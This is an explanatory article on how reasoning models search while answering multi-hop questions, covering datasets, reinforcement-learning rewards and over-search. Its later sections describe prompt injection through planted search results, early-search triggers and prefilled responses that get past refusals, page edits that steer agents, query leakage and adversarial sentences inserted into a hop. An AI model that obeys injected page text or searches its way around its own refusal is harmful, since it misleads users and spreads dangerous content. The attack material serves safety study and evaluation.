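# How reasoning models search while answering multi-hop questions, and the attacks this makes possible

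## Multi-hop questions and models that search while they reason

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool while it reasons. The model reasons in writing, issues a query, reads the results and reasons again, repeating this cycle, called the search loop, until it gives an answer. Web search in chat assistants can work this way, and so do "deep research" products, which may run many searches for one request. The loop gives the model access to facts missing from its training data. It also brings text written by strangers into the model's reasoning, often several times in one run, and that text can affect what the model searches for next.

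Much of the research on search agents uses multi-hop questions. Answering a multi-hop question takes several facts, and finding one tells you what to look up next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke, then look up his birthday. The paper calls Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, the bridge entity. A hop is a move from one text to another, not a step of logic. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate contexts a question requires, so a question that takes five inferences from one paragraph has a single hop.

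### Four sets of questions

Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 questions after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultihopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, and attached to each question the facts that lead to its answer (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*). In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined single-fact questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, as a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check.

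According to InfoQ (2025), BrowseComp's question writers started from a fact and combined several of its characteristics into a question with a very large search space, then confirmed that the answer did not appear on the first page of five different Google searches. Older Wikipedia-based datasets are still in use; *ConRAG* (2026), for example, relies on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA.

Not every question in these sets requires a chain of lookups. HotpotQA contains comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Answering that takes two facts, but the reader knows from the start which two to look up. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, 42% required the reader to find a bridge entity before taking the second hop.

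Models can also answer some multi-hop questions through shortcuts that skip the earlier hops. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a HotpotQA question that seems to require identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, then finding the satirical novel for which he is best known. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step. They argue that this matters because a shortcut can succeed more often than the full chain of reasoning. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, it completes all *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. If it can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*, the shortcut succeeds with probability *r* for a chain of any length. With *p* at 0.8 and four hops, the full chain works at most 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time succeeds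 more often. Trivedi and colleagues therefore kept only combinations in which a strong model failed on the later part after they masked the answer to the earlier part.

Models can also skip the hops by recalling an answer from memory, even on BrowseComp. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports a study by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu, in which one model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp without any search tools. A high score on a multi-hop set is therefore weak evidence that a model found its answers by searching. When the researchers gave the search tool back but removed every document that supported the answers, the model's score fell to 8.0%. This suggests that unhelpful search results can pull a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

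### One retrieval or many, a closed collection or the open web

The older way to connect a language model to documents is retrieval-augmented generation. In its standard form, the system retrieves passages once and gives them to the model, which then answers. This works when a passage resembles the question and contains the answer. It tends to fail on multi-hop questions, because the passage with the final fact may share almost no words with the question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search loop in which the model itself decides when to search, how to word or refine the query, and how to use the results in its reasoning. Developers increasingly teach these decisions by reinforcement learning, which rewards runs that end well.

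*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts searching a curated document store with searching the open web. The owner of a store can audit it and remove a bad document. Web content changes continually, and search companies rank it with private algorithms, so the developer of a search agent can't control which pages exist or which appear first.

Both single searches and search loops can use either a closed collection or the open web. One system that Dong and colleagues tested searches the web once, using the user's exact question, and the model answers from the results. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) ran search loops over both kinds of source. The closed collection was the 2018 English Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages of roughly 100 words, and the open source was Google. In both cases,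 the model received the top three results for each query. When a loop searches a frozen copy of Wikipedia, retrieved text can still influence later queries, but outsiders cannot add pages to the collection.

### A run with two searches

A run's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and final answer. In the format that Yang and colleagues use, markers separate these four kinds of text. The model has written instructions to reason first whenever it gets new information, to search any number of times for knowledge it lacks, and to answer once it needs nothing more. After the model completes a query, the surrounding software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues writing from there. The retrieved passages are therefore part of the same continuous text as the model's reasoning, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on both.

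One short published trajectory comes from a search-trained model, meaning an instruction-tuned model that developers have trained further, by reinforcement learning, to use a search tool. The model is from Alibaba's Qwen family. The question is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country of Martín Ramírez Pech's party. The model begins by listing two unknowns, the country and the winner. It notes that it has no information about Ramírez Pech or his party, so it starts with the country. It first searches for who he is and what his political party is. The results, which the published trace condenses to a line, link him to the Labor Party (PT) in Mexico. Once it has the country, the model searches for who won the 2018 presidential election in Mexico. The results name Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model correctly gives his name as its answer.

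Before the run, the researchers chose the question, the instructions, the format, the search tool and the number of passages per query. They also had the model always take its most probable next word, so that the same input would produce the same output. The model itself split the question, chose which part to take first, wrote both queries and decided to stop after the second. It took the word "Mexico" in the second query from the first set of results, since the word doesn't appear in the question.

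Suppose the first search had instead returned a page that confused Mexico's PT with Brazil's Workers' Party, which has the same initials. The model would then have used its second query to search for Brazil and found accurate pages about Jair Bolsonaro's victory there. It would have given a wrong answer based on those pages, and checking them would not have revealed the mistake.

Real runs are often less orderly than this. In the study that The Decoder reports, more than half of all queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier results, and agents used relevant evidence less than a third of the time when it appeared. Retrieved text therefore doesn't determine every later query, and its influence has to be measured case by case. Early mistakes can still affect later searches. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* covers DiscoBench, a test of multi-step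 questions with deliberate ambiguities, on which a model that picks the wrong entity at an early step goes on to run well-formed searches that miss the target. The best of eleven recent models got 43.1% of these tasks right without a hint that the question might be ambiguous.

A good result at the top of the list also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) replayed models' own wrong answers to them and varied the evidence they received. When the right page was placed first in the results, the models often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the model's context raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral delivery. Even then, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. A page can fail to affect an answer because the search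 engine never returned it, because the model never opened it, or because the model read it and kept its earlier answer.

### Refusal and prompt injection

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow instructions, respond in ways that people prefer, and refuse harmful requests. When a user asks for help with money laundering, an instruction-tuned model typically first says that it cannot help, then offers something harmless instead. Yang and colleagues saw this behavior carry over into searching. A search-trained Qwen model refused such a request and then searched for the consequences of money laundering instead of methods. These refusals are text that the model generates, usually near the start of its response. A commercial product may add other safeguards, such as a filter on queries, but instruction tuning alone does not provide such a filter.

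Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It uses the model's tendency to follow instructions against the user. For example, a web page about hotels might contain a line telling AI systems to recommend one particular hotel. The user didn't write that line and may never see it, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's question, and only the model's training determines which of the two it follows.

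A planted page, which a tester or attacker places among search results, may contain an instruction or a false claim. A false claim, such as a wrong election result, works only if the model treats it as true. Dong and colleagues include both types in their tests, which cover five kinds of risk: prompt injection, harmful output, biased content, advertising and misinformation.

### Model judges and attack success rates

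Studies of search agents produce more trajectories than people can easily read, so researchers usually have another language model score them. Yang and colleagues used Prometheus-2, a model trained for evaluation. It applied written rubrics with scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 100. Two of the scores, refusal and answer safety, cover everything the agent wrote in a run. The third, search safety, covers each query the agent emitted, with higher scores for safer queries.

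To check the model judge, two people independently scored 100 of the same responses. The rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.88 for refusal, 0.82 for answer safety and 0.86 for search safety, and the scores fell within one point of each other in 92%, 82% and 90% of cases. The judge and the human raters agreed well on which responses were worse than others, but less closely on absolute scores, since a one-point difference on the rubric is 25 points on the rescaled range. The judge was also more lenient, giving an average answer-safety score of 75 compared with the human raters' 70. It tended to rate harmful content as too safe when the wording was neutral. When a model followed an empty search with a new, more specific query, the judge sometimes mistook this for a refusal, which would raise the scores of a model that keeps searching. All 100 responses came from one search-trained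 model under one kind of attack, so the judge's errors may differ for other models.

Dong and colleagues gave their judge a narrower task. The judge receives the user's question, the agent's response and a checklist describing one specific bad outcome, and returns yes or no. Human reviewers agreed with it more than 95% of the time. Researchers use such verdicts to calculate the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attack produced the outcome its designers defined as success.

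In this test set, the tester puts the unreliable page into the results of the first search, so the rate does not measure how hard it would be to get such a page ranked there. Dong and colleagues also kept only test cases in which the planted page had already misled a baseline agent that behaved safely without it. This removes tests that could never have worked, but it also means that the 300 cases are not a sample of ordinary searches. Their highest rate, 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini in the single-retrieval system, is therefore not an estimate of how many users would receive a bad answer. If such a page reached one search in a thousand, the same rate would imply harm in fewer than one search in a thousand.

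The figure can also be too low. The testers planted only one page per question, did not tailor it to the agent, and did not interfere with later searches, but a determined attacker could do all of these things. Measured success also depends on which part of the trajectory is judged. Dong and colleagues judge only the final response, so an agent that sent a dangerous query and then wrote a harmless answer could pass their test. The same query would lower the agent's score on the search-safety measure used by Yang and colleagues.

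## How training teaches a model when and what to search

Many early search agents were not trained to search. Their developers described the search tool in the prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and relied on what the model could already do. WebGPT, a 2021 system that used the web to answer questions, was an exception, as OpenAI trained it by imitation and reinforcement learning. Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, so that the model forms its search habits during training. Those habits affect which questions trigger a search, how the model words its queries, and when it stops searching. They therefore also affect how often outside text enters a run.

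### Search by prompting

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's PaLM-540B model six HotpotQA questions that people had worked through by hand. Each example repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation, and the model continued the pattern on new questions. It could take three actions: open a Wikipedia page by name and receive its first five sentences, find the next sentence on that page containing a given string, or finish with an answer. A thought adds text that later thoughts and actions can build on, but it changes nothing outside the model.

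This method, also called ReAct, exactly matched the reference answer on 27.4% of HotpotQA questions. A version that searched without writing thoughts scored 25.7%, and one that reasoned without searching scored 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories to see why runs failed. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. However, 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, and another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Their best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking a majority vote among answers reasoned from memory.

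A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes ReAct's performance in a text-based game to the close similarity between the worked examples and the new task. Even using synonyms in the examples affected the results. The critique concerns planning, so it doesn't show how much the thoughts help with questions that need a search, but it gives a reason to doubt that a handful of examples teaches a general skill.

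In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) started from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which is open and writes long chains of reasoning. On hard science questions it wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average, which they took as a sign of missing knowledge. Their instructions let the model search whenever it needed to. Each time the model completed a query, the software paused it and fetched up to ten documents through Bing. The same model then condensed the documents in a separate pass, and only the condensed text entered the main chain of reasoning.

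On average across four multi-hop datasets, Search-o1 matched the reference answer on 44.0% of questions, compared with 33.9% when the same model received ten documents only at the start. A version that searched repeatedly without the condensing step reached 41.8%, so most of the gain came from repeated searching. On single-fact questions, repeated searching made almost no difference.

Smaller models benefit less reliably from the same instructions. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, applied the Search-o1 method to Qwen3-4B-Thinking and scored its answers by word overlap with the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. On the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA that chain one fact to the next, Search-o1 scored 48.1 and a single retrieval scored 20.5. On HotpotQA's comparison questions, where both lookups are known from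 the start, Search-o1 scored 38.9 and a single retrieval scored 48.6. On MuSiQue's four-hop questions, both scored about 10. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, got a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which averaged 20.6% on seven question sets with Search-o1 prompting and 30.4% with a single retrieval. They responded by training the model to search.

### Training on the final answer

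In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, a rule scores the attempt, and training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. This avoids two problems with other methods. Training by imitation would require many example trajectories with good searches, which take a lot of work to produce. Ordinary gradient training can't pass through a search engine, because there is no way to calculate how a small change in the model's weights would change the search results.

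In Search-R1, each attempt starts with a question from HotpotQA or from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The model runs the search loop and receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for each query. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions. The training data doesn't label queries as good or bad. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference string and 0 if it doesn't.

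The training then seeks the model that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model).

The expectation averages over the training questions and the trajectories the model produces for them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this difference. If β were zero, training could change the model in any way that raised its score. Yang and colleagues, whose search-trained models appeared in the previous section, set β at 0.001.

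A trajectory mixes the model's own text with text from Wikipedia. Ordinary training would treat both alike, so a correct answer would make the model more likely to write the retrieved passages itself. Search-R1 therefore marks each token (a word or part of a word) 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from the search results, and excludes tokens marked 0 from both the learning signal and the drift penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% when Jin and colleagues trained it with this masking and 34.3% when they trained it without.

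The model still reads the masked passages during the run. Training changes how it responds to them without making it better at writing like Wikipedia.

To turn rewards into updates, Jin and colleagues used two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) compares each generated token's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that produced the trajectory. Call this ratio ρ. The algorithm also needs an advantage *A*, an estimate of how much better the run turned out than expected at that point. For each token it maximizes

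min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*).

The clip keeps the ratio within a narrow band. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further does not increase the training objective. This prevents a few lucky runs from changing the model too much in one round.

PPO computes advantages using a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished trajectory. In the previous section's question about Martín Ramírez Pech's party, if the critic's prediction rises after the search that links the party to Mexico, the tokens of that query can receive a higher advantage than those of a later, useless one. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) instead samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards, so it needs no critic.

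In Jin and colleagues' tests, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed after many training steps. They preferred PPO because it remained stable. GRPO had the higher average final score in three of four pairings of model size and starting model, but PPO produced the best single result, 43.1%.

That best result was a 41% relative improvement over the 30.4% the same model scored with a single retrieval. The 3-billion-parameter model's relative gain was 20%. Training the larger model to reason without a search tool gave only 27.6%, so practice on the questions doesn't explain the improvement. Scores on hard questions stayed low. On MuSiQue, the larger model rose from 5.8% to 19.6%. One version of the smaller model scored only 8.8% on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that Google gets wrong, although prompting alone had reached 32.0%.

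These 2025 results come from small models that searched a frozen Wikipedia. Much of the later work uses the same basic method in harder settings. Yang and colleagues list 13 frameworks for training models to use tools, ten of which support search, and most of these rely on outcome rewards. One from 2026, LiteResearcher, trains a 4-billion-parameter model for web search inside a lightweight virtual world. Searching is still unreliable in stronger models. On DiscoBench, the test with deliberate ambiguities, even the best recent model failed more than half of the tasks without a hint.

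### From rewards to individual queries

Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer exactly matched the reference, so a model that answered "López Obrador" could lose the whole reward if the reference gave his full name. In Yao and colleagues' sample, 29% of ReAct's failures were right answers worded slightly differently from the reference. Yang and colleagues also required an exact match, after normalizing the text, but gave partial credit for format and retrieval.

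| Final answer | Format | Retrieved passages | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Not considered | 1.0 |
| Correct | Invalid | Not considered | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Valid | Contain the true answer | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Valid | Do not contain the true answer | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Invalid | Not considered | 0.1 |
| None | Invalid | Not considered | 0.0 |

A valid format has reasoning first, then at least one search, then an answer. If this rule is applied strictly, a model earns 0.8 for a correct answer from memory and 1.0 for a correct answer after searching. This gives the model a small incentive to search even when it already knows the answer. The increase from 0.2 to 0.3 in the table is the only part of the reward that depends on what the searches found.

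GRPO turns each of these rewards into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question. Suppose five attempts at the Ramírez Pech question go as follows.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches, correct answer | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.22 |
| Three searches, the last a needless repeat, correct answer | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.22 |
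| A passage names the winner, but the model names someone else | 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.64 |
| The model confuses the party with Brazil's and names Bolsonaro | 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| The model guesses after one search | 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The mean is 2.7 / 5 = 0.54. The squared differences add up to 0.712, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.712 / 5, or about 0.377. Dividing each difference by 0.377 gives the last column.

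Every token that the model generated in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning, a query or the answer. The needless third search in the second attempt gets 1.22, the same as the search that found the winner. In the fourth attempt, a sensible first query asking who Ramírez Pech is gets −0.90 because of a mistake made later. (Search-R1 also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a single token counts for less in a long attempt than in a short one.)

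Over many questions, some of this misplaced credit cancels out. If all five attempts had opened with the same query, its advantages would sum to zero and, apart from the effect of length, the update would leave that query's probability roughly unchanged. Useless queries are harder to eliminate, because a search that neither helps nor hurts will keep appearing in successful attempts, and the reward doesn't penalize it.

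An attempt's advantage also depends on how the rest of the group did. The third attempt earned partial credit for finding the right passage, but its advantage is negative, so the update makes its queries less likely. If all five answers were wrong and only one attempt had retrieved the right passage, the rewards would be 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the advantages 2.0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The attempt that found the passage would then be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer was in the first group. The retrieval credit thus matters most for questions that the model cannot yet answer. If all five rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. Lin and colleagues describe DAPO, a successor to GRPO that filters out questions the model always or never gets right.

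### Rewards that encourage, ration or grade searches

Researchers have adjusted the reward in several ways to gain more control over searching. *ReSearch* (2025) stays close to the basic method, using GRPO and giving the model no examples of reasoning to imitate. According to Yang and colleagues, its reward is based on both the answer and the format.

R1-Searcher (2025), according to the same summary, adds a bonus when the model uses search. This can help early in training, since a model that never searches can't learn that searching raises its score. But needless searches earn the bonus too. OTC (2025) instead rewards the model for making fewer tool calls. This saves time and money, but a model can also avoid a call by guessing.

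Agentic reinforced policy optimization (ARPO) addresses the problem in the worked example, where every step gets the same credit. Yang and colleagues describe it as giving partial credit to individual steps of reasoning and tool use. A good first query can then lose less credit for a later mistake.

Training can also score each search by what it adds, if the training data identify the documents needed for each question. For every needed document, the software records how closely the best passage found so far resembles it. A search's score is its gain, the average improvement in these matches, minus a penalty, the share of returned passages that the model has already seen. Suppose a question needs two documents, and the first search raises the match with one of them from 0 to 0.8. The gain is 0.4, with no penalty. If the model repeats the query and gets the same passages, the gain is 0 and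 the penalty is 1, so the second search scores −1. This method would have given different scores to the second and third searches in the table's second attempt. However, nobody has identified the supporting documents for most questions that people ask a search agent, so those searches can't be scored this way.

### Too many searches, too few, and leading queries

An outcome reward can teach a model to search by default. Jin and colleagues saw the number of searches rise during training. Responses became shorter over roughly the first 100 steps, as the model dropped filler words, and then grew longer as it searched more often. Accuracy improved over the same period, so many of the extra searches were presumably useful.

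*SAAS* (2026) studies unnecessary searches. An agent trained from scratch on an outcome reward came to rely more and more on searching. The paper distinguishes searching on a question that needs no search from continuing to search after finding the useful results. The reward gave the agent no information about either. A fixed penalty for searching didn't solve the problem, because the model's abilities change during training and a penalty that suits one stage may not suit the next.

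*Search Wisely* (2025) defines over-search as a search whose result the model could have derived from its own knowledge and earlier steps, and under-search as a step that the model takes without searching and gets wrong. To measure the over-search rate, the researchers cut a trajectory off just before each search and had the same model answer the query from memory. They counted the search as unnecessary if another model judged this answer equivalent to the original answer obtained with the search.

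This test counts some reasonable searches as over-search, such as one that confirms a date the model only half remembered. The model may have had no way of knowing that its memory was right. The rate also depends on whether the two answers agree, and both can be wrong even when they do.

*HiPRAG* (2025) runs a similar check during training and uses the result in the model's reward. For steps without a search, another model checks the facts and the logic, and an error counts as under-search. Correcting under-search can conflict with correcting over-search. If the training also punishes steps that are correct but incomplete, the model learns not to rely on what it knows and searches too much again.

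Off-the-shelf models over-search as well. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer because they ask about the future (such as who won the 2030 World Cup), contain a false premise or leave out something essential. The right response to these is to decline to answer or ask for clarification. Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their average rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

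One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the second figure, since its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Among the other eight, changes ranged from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 0.5. Searching seems to make most models somewhat more willing to answer unanswerable questions, but the average exaggerates the effect for a typical model. The comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from search training, because the researchers tested each finished model with and without a search tool.

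Xie and colleagues also measured token use per correct response. Their formula adds the tokens the model generates, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for every search, then divides the total by the number of correct responses. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini make more searches, up to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions leveled off at around seven. Its abstentions got worse with more searching, and its token use per correct response rose throughout. Telling o4-mini to reason harder had a similar effect. Between the lowest and highest settings, token use per correct response nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

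When a model searches also matters. Yu and colleagues let three reasoning models search once, with results that always contained every document needed for the answer. They varied only how much the model had written beforehand. The answers got worse as the reasoning before the search got longer. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they found that longer reasoning drew more of the model's attention away from the documents as it processed them. Placing the documents both before and after the earlier reasoning recovered much of the loss. An agent that searches late may therefore run a full search and make little use of the results.

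Counting a model's searches doesn't show whether its queries were leading. A model that has already generated a likely answer may search for that answer by name and find pages that seem to support it. The agents in the study that The Decoder reported may often have done this, since they drew most of their queries from their own reasoning. An outcome reward discourages leading queries only when the final answer is wrong, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the queries were leading.

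### What the rewards leave out

None of the rewards described here depends on whether a query is harmful. This matters little during training because the questions are harmless trivia, for which the most useful query usually stays close to the question. But if the model does the same with a request for help with a crime, it searches for how to commit the crime. The drift penalty is the only term in the objective that could preserve the starting model's caution, but training computes it on the trivia questions. The model can stay close to the starting model on those questions and still change its behavior on harmful requests, which training never samples. Yang and colleagues found that search training weakens caution under certain conditions, and they tested an added penalty that largely restored it.

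The rewards also don't depend on whether a source is reliable. In Search-R1, every passage comes from the same frozen copy of Wikipedia, so the model gets little practice in choosing between a trustworthy page and a forged one. Training on the live web discourages trust in false pages somewhat, because a model that believes one will often give a wrong answer and lose reward. But a page that adds an advertisement, slants the reasoning or causes three pointless searches doesn't lower the reward if the final answer still matches. The partial credit for retrieval depends only on whether the true answer appears somewhere in the passages, so a forged page containing it would get the same 0.3 as an encyclopedia article.

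## How a search loop differs from a single prompt

A model answering a single prompt receives all its input before it writes anything, whereas in a search loop its own output determines part of what it reads next. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact notation for this. This SafeSearch is a training method, unrelated to the test set of the same name by Dong and colleagues.

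### The loop in notation

At step *t*, the model reads a context

Cₜ = (I, x, r₁…rₜ₋₁, q₁…qₜ₋₁, D₁…Dₜ₋₁).

I is the agent instruction, which tells the model how to reason and use the search tool, and x is the user's request. The other terms are all the earlier reasoning (r), queries (q) and retrieved documents (D). From this context the model produces either

(rₜ, qₜ), more reasoning and a query, if t < Tₓ, or

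o, the final answer, if t = Tₓ.

The search tool R returns the documents Dₜ = R(qₜ) for query qₜ. The model produces Tₓ outputs for request x. The last output is the answer and each earlier one is a search query, so a run contains Tₓ − 1 searches. If the model answers without searching, Tₓ is 1.

In the Ramírez Pech run, q₁ was the search for the politician and his party, q₂ was the search for the winner in Mexico, and Tₓ was 3.

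In the same notation, a model without a search tool reads (I, x), and a single-retrieval system reads (I, x, R(x)), because it searches for the user's exact words. A developer can assemble and inspect either input before the model starts. In a loop, nobody can assemble C₂ until the model has written q₁, and nobody knows Tₓ until the run is over. Developers usually limit the number of search rounds. Yang and colleagues allowed at most two per question when they trained with PPO and four with GRPO. A limit bounds the amount of outside text, but the developer still can't know beforehand what that text will be.

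A search loop can add a lot of web text to a model's context. The questions in Dong and colleagues' test set are mostly 10 to 35 words long. Each search normally returned five pages, each cut off at 2,000 tokens, and one type of agent could search three times. Its context could then hold 30,000 tokens of web text alongside a one-sentence question.

### What the later steps change

A model that refuses a request usually does so near the start of its response, when it has read only I and x. A filter on incoming requests also checks only x. The documents in D₁ arrive after both checks. Zhan and colleagues describe how this could go wrong when a user asks for help with a kidnapping. The agent may search for real cases to explain the legal consequences, then find operational details in the results and write an answer that follows its sources instead of its original intention. The request can also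 be innocent, such as a question about which antivirus software works best, in which case nothing in x indicates that the search will return a bad page. A system could repeat its checks at every step, since each new context includes the new documents, but the loop doesn't require this.

The documents in D₁ also affect q₂, because the model writes q₂ after reading them. A page in a loop can therefore influence which other pages the model sees, and not just the answer as in a single-retrieval system, even if the page's author has no control over the search engine.

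Finally, a query has effects outside the conversation. In a chat without tools, the text passes between the user and the company that runs the model. A query goes to a search provider as soon as the model completes it, and the model can't undo this by refusing later. Several queries together may disclose more than any one of them. In the Ramírez Pech run, q₁ contained the name of a little-known politician and q₂ concerned a particular election, so someone who saw both could nearly reconstruct the question. If the question had been private, this would have been query leakage, the disclosure of private information through the searches a model sends out. When the loop searches a local copy of Wikipedia, the queries can stay on the developer's machines.

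### Who can change or read parts of a run

| Party | Can change | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request x and, with some kinds of access, the opening words of the response | The answer, plus any reasoning and queries the product displays |
| Author of a page | The text of that page, which may become part of some Dₜ | The agent's responses to questions the author puts to it |
| Search provider | Which documents are in Dₜ, and their order | Every query qₜ |
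| Observer of the traffic | Nothing, if the observer only watches | The timing and size of messages, and the queries themselves if the connection isn't encrypted |

The user may be the attacker, since anyone who can type a request can ask the model to begin by searching. That request can act as an early-search trigger, an input that makes the model search before it can refuse. Some programming interfaces, and any model that people run themselves, also let the user write the first words of the response. Yang and colleagues treated writing the first words mainly as a diagnostic tool, because ordinary chat users can't do it.

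*Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can reorder a page's sentences, change its tone and layout, and add true statements, as any Wikipedia editor or contributor to a company wiki can. The attacker can't change the user's question, the agent instruction, the search tool or the model, and can't force a page into the results. But an attacker who edits a page that already ranks well may not need to. When Zhou and colleagues ran their altered pages through a retriever that matches texts by meaning, 97.1% stayed in the top three results. Before making the edits permanent, the attacker can also query a public agent and watch what it searches for next.

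A search provider has more control over Dₜ than any page author, because it can add, remove and reorder documents. Dong and colleagues' testers used this kind of control when they inserted a page directly into the results. Even an honest provider can return different pages for the same query on different days, so repeating a question with the same model settings may produce a different run. To compare agents fairly, Dong and colleagues stored search results and reused them.

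An observer between the agent and the search provider has the weakest position. Encryption hides the wording of queries from this observer, but it doesn't by itself hide the timing or size of messages. Because the model searches only when its reasoning requires it, the number and spacing of messages can reveal some information about the run.

### A wrong country followed by true pages

Suppose again that a false page in D₁ makes the model search for Brazil's election instead of Mexico's and answer "Jair Bolsonaro". If each search returns three results, five of the six pages the model reads may be true.

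The pages in D₂ support the answer and don't contradict the false page in D₁, because a report on Brazil's election wouldn't normally mention Ramírez Pech. If the question had also required the winner's birthplace, a third search would have returned accurate pages about Bolsonaro's. Each further hop adds true evidence about the wrong country. The model is likely to find a contradiction only if it returns to the first hop and searches again for Ramírez Pech's party.

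The model also misses the mistake because Brazil fits the rest of the question. If the false page had named Argentina, which held no presidential election in 2018, the second search would have found no winner, and the model would have had a reason to reconsider. An error is most likely to go unnoticed when the wrong entity also fits every later query.

In a search loop, one wrong intermediate answer can misdirect later searches even without an attacker. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that uses each intermediate answer to direct the next retrieval, and reports a four-hop question the system got wrong. The correct chain runs from California to Samuel Brannan, then to Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system found California but then accepted Francis J. Banfield, who was plausible but not supported by the evidence. It went on to New York City and answered New Jersey. The evidence it retrieved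 for the last hop was coherent but concerned the wrong place.

*THOR* (2026) defines error accumulation as small early inaccuracies that spread and grow until the final prediction is unreliable, even though each hop looks plausible. It attributes the problem to two mechanisms. First, later queries are functions of earlier outputs, as in Zhan and colleagues' notation. Second, long contexts interfere with reasoning, so a model may reinterpret conclusions it had already reached.

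How easily a system can recover from a wrong answer depends on its design. *GRASP* (2026) splits a question into parts and gives each part to a separate sub-agent, which works from the answers of earlier ones. A sub-agent can retry its own search, but once it has committed to an answer, the system can't revisit it. If that answer is wrong, every later sub-agent uses its whole budget on a chain that can no longer be correct. Recovery is easier, at least in principle, in the loop that Zhan and colleagues describe, because the original request and all earlier documents remain in Cₜ and the model can return to the first hop at any step.

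### Attacks on a single hop, from 2021 to 2026

Researchers attacked individual hops before models ran their own searches. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, used HotpotQA questions with a fixed set of paragraphs. For each question, they traced the chain of entities and relations that leads to the answer and matched parts of the question to hops in that chain. They then changed the relation in one hop, paired it with a fake answer and inserted the resulting sentence into the paragraphs. One question was which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii's capital. The answer is Laysan, but after they inserted a sentence with a different direction and a made-up island of Guangzhou, the model answered Guangzhou.

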